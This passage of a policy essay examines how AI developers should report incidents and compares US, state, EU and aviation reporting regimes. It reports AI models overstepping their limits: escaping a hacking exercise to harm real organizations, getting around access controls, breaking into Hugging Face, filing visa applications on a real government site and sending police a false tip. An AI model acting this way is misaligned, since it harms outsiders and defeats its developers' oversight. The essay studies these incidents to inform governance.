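In another case, a government body reported the behavior before the developer did. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

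The October disclosures concerned milder behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. One model had been practicing on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them. A model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

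| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Victim learned of the developer's role | Public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

In each case, most of the delay came before the developer knew what its model had done. Once they knew, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, and Anthropic told the State Department within about two weeks. Legal protection for reports could shorten only the much briefer delay between discovery and reporting.

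The table includes only incidents that came to light, so it would omit a similar one that a developer found and kept quiet about. OpenAI's candor is also weaker evidence of voluntary sharing than it looks, because Hugging Face had called the police and already had the name of an OpenAI server. Anthropic's July report is better evidence, since two of the victims had noticed nothing, but Anthropic wrote it when journalists and officials were asking every developer the same question.

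### Whether the 2015 Act would have helped

The 2015 Act was in force throughout these incidents. Hugging Face could have used it to share the attackers' addresses, accounts and methods, all of which look like ordinary cyber threat indicators whether the attacker is a person or a model. If Hugging Face had circulated the name of the OpenAI server when it announced the breach, OpenAI might have recognized its own equipment a few days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but a few days mattered because OpenAI's models were still attacking its internal systems on July 19.

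In this case, the familiar kind of sharing would have exposed a developer's fault because the victim did the reporting. That kind of sharing works only if the victim notices the incident, and two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July report had no indicators to share.

OpenAI's earlier warning signs are a harder case. From late May, it could have told other developers that its models were finding unapproved ways onto the internet. The Act might have protected some of that information as a security vulnerability. But OpenAI's leaders had not recognized its importance, so there was no plan to share it for the lawyers to block. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

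The Act also offers little protection against the consequences a developer would fear most. Hugging Face could still sue over the break-in and use the report as evidence. The limit on regulators covers only "lawful activities", and a model's unauthorized entry into someone else's computers may not be lawful. The model submitted the visa applications through a public form and compromised no system, so a report of them might not qualify as an indicator.

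### How the government responded

Other developers could draw mixed lessons from the reaction to Anthropic's October report. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, publicly described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and said this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

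The task force may not have the power to do much, because it has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for reporting breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules, and it started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for incidents during training.

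On October 14, as part of an investigation, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It also planned to compel executives to testify. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot for children and other users.

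The FTC's demands came five days after Anthropic's report, but the report did not start the investigation, which dates from the summer (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation became public in September amid scrutiny of incidents that the companies had *not* disclosed (Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*), so withholding incidents had not prevented regulatory attention. A cautious lawyer would still notice that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the task force that wants companies to report immediately, which means a developer cannot easily tell the task force about an incident without also telling the FTC.

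The task force seems to have recognized the problem. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Like the antitrust agencies' guidance, such limits would not bind states or private plaintiffs.

### Should a report be safe from regulators?

The case for protection is that people do not volunteer evidence against themselves. Regulators who punish a company for what it reports will receive fewer and vaguer reports, written mostly by lawyers. A single candid report can be valuable. Anthropic's search after OpenAI's announcement found three victims, two of whom would not otherwise have known. If fear of the FTC had led OpenAI to say less, that search might have started later or not at all.

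However, a legal shield could hide faults from the people who most need to know about them. The 2015 Act's supporters could describe companies as victims, but a developer whose model has broken into a hospital's computers is not a victim. The hospital needs to know which files the model took, its patients may deserve compensation, and a regulator may need to stop the developer's tests. If the developer could feel it had done its duty by telling a few competitors in confidence, the hospital might never learn of the break-in.

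A ban on regulatory use would also limit regulators more in AI than it did in cybersecurity. A regulator can usually learn of a bank breach from other sources, but when a model misbehaves inside a developer's test environment, the developer may hold the only records. A regulator that could not act on the developer's report might have no lawful way to learn what happened.

This is a reason not to copy the 2015 rule for incidents that affect outsiders. The rule makes more sense for near misses, where no outsider needs compensation and the main value of a report is what other developers can learn from it.

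### Protecting the report but not the facts

Congress could choose an option between full immunity and none by protecting the document a developer submits but not the underlying facts, which others could still obtain in other ways. The federal cyber incident reporting law of 2022 does this. A plaintiff cannot use a company's report as evidence or obtain drafts written solely to prepare it, but the law does not extend this protection to the company's logs, emails and other ordinary records.

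In the case of the visa applications, this rule would keep Anthropic's report out of court. The State Department could still use its website's records, and a plaintiff could still demand the model's transcripts and question the engineers. Although Anthropic would in theory be no worse off for having reported, its lawyers would still hesitate because everyone could learn from the report which transcripts to ask for.

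Congress could go further and forbid regulators to use a report even as a lead. Regulators would then have to prove that they had learned of the incident independently, which is difficult when the developer holds all the records. A company might also report an incident mainly to prevent regulators from acting on it.

Another option is to reduce penalties without hiding anything. A developer might avoid a fine if it reported within days, told the victims first and fixed the cause, but it would still have to pay for the damage. It would lose the benefit if it had acted deliberately or had known about the problem for months. The 2022 law has a version of this incentive. If a company fails to report and the government has to subpoena the information, the government may give it to prosecutors and regulators.

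Who receives the report matters too. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion because it was preparing records for METR, and OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess its models' behavior. An outside research group with access to the records can find what an internal search missed, and it cannot fine anyone. But METR and Redwood worked by agreement with the companies, so a developer with more to hide could decline to invite them.

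### Laws that require reports

A legal duty to report makes candor less of a disadvantage, because competitors have to report too. Four laws show how such a duty might work.

| | US law of 2022 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company, or a ransom payment | Critical safety incident involving an advanced model | Similar to California's | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
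| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Recipient | CISA | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records laws, with limits on use in court and by regulators | Exempt from public-records law; other agencies may receive reports | Amendments draw on California's law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
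| Status | Needs a final rule, which CISA postponed from October 2025 to May 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The triggers matter more than the deadlines. The 2022 law applies to the company that suffers an incident, so it would be aimed at Hugging Face, if the final rule covers it, and not at OpenAI as the source. (OpenAI's models also attacked its own systems, which might count separately.)

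California's law is aimed at developers, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term refers to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

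OpenAI's models got around the company's controls, and the test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether the incident showed enough added risk for the law to apply. The visa applications almost certainly fall outside the law. It is therefore possible that California received no report of either incident and that no developer broke the law.

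The EU's definition includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying code, which several leading developers have signed, gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. That category is the closest match to the Hugging Face incident, but the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

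Once they understood what had happened, OpenAI and Anthropic reported faster than California's 15-day deadline would have required. A deadline is more useful against a company that would prefer not to report. But if the deadline starts at discovery, such a company has a reason not to look for anything to report. A reporting law works better if companies must also keep test records and either search them or let an outsider search them.

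Mandatory reports also tend to contain little detail, because a company that must report will meet the definition and may add nothing more. The task force's demand that companies disclose "incidents involving their models" is instead too broad, since it covers nearly everything and leaves its terms undefined. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI published its own framework in September, along with six more incidents. A company's own framework can cover minor events that no legislature would list, but the company can change it.

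### What aviation does

Aviation has half a century of experience in getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA's pilots.

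The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA accounts of what went wrong. NASA removes their names, looks for patterns and issues alerts.

The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the person filed a report within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. This again protects the report but not the underlying facts, and the waiver gives people a concrete benefit for reporting.

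The system is very good at getting people to report. NASA has received more than two million reports, and recently about 100,000 a year. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but better cockpit warnings, training and data analysis contributed too, and nobody has determined how much of the drop came from confidential reports.

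Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that data collected from October 2021 to December 2024 showed more than 15,000 occasions when helicopters and airliners came close to each other there.

NASA's system relies on individuals, whereas an AI incident report would usually come from a company. The FAA has a separate program for companies that lets an airline avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation and fixes it. A program this lenient can become a way to avoid enforcement. In 2007, Southwest Airlines kept flying 46 aircraft after disclosing that it had missed required inspections for cracks on them. An FAA supervisor allowed this, and the case came to light because FAA inspectors complained to Congress.

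AI differs from aviation in ways that make confidential reporting harder. NASA can disguise a pilot by removing a name and a date because there are thousands of flights a day, but there are so few leading AI developers that an account of an unusual test might identify the company. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, which developers do to a lesser degree. Finally, aviation's voluntary reports supplement licensing, inspections and compulsory accident investigations, while AI developers in the United States face much less oversight of this kind.

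A scheme for AI could still borrow the practice of taking reports from individuals. Under such a scheme, the OpenAI team that saw unauthorized internet access in May might have told an independent body that the company's leaders had overlooked something. An employee has less to lose from a report than the company does, provided the company cannot retaliate.

### Which scheme suits which information

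The different kinds of AI threat information call for different rules, mainly because they embarrass different people.

| Information | Suitable scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of misuse | Voluntary sharing with protections like the 2015 Act's | The report describes an outsider, and members can expect warnings in return |
| Jailbreaks and other weaknesses | Confidential sharing with those who can fix them | Early publication would help attackers |
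| Dangerous capabilities | Required reports to a government testing body | The government needs time to prepare defenses |
| Model behavior that harmed no outsider | Confidential reports to an independent body, as in aviation | Other developers can learn from it, and nobody needs compensation |
| Model behavior that reached outsiders | Required reports, with notice to victims and no immunity for the harm | Victims may not know what happened |

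For the last group, the law could still keep the report itself out of court and reduce fines for developers that disclose promptly. It should let regulators investigate the facts in the report, since they may have no other source. Publication can wait until the victims have fixed their systems. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations for this reason and at their request, even though the White House wanted full public transparency.

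A case can move quickly between the last two groups. OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission by late May, and they broke into Hugging Face on July 11. For those six weeks, the matter looked to people inside the company like a problem with its test equipment. A developer could easily report a problem of that kind, and Anthropic's later search suggests that other developers would have had good reason to read the report.
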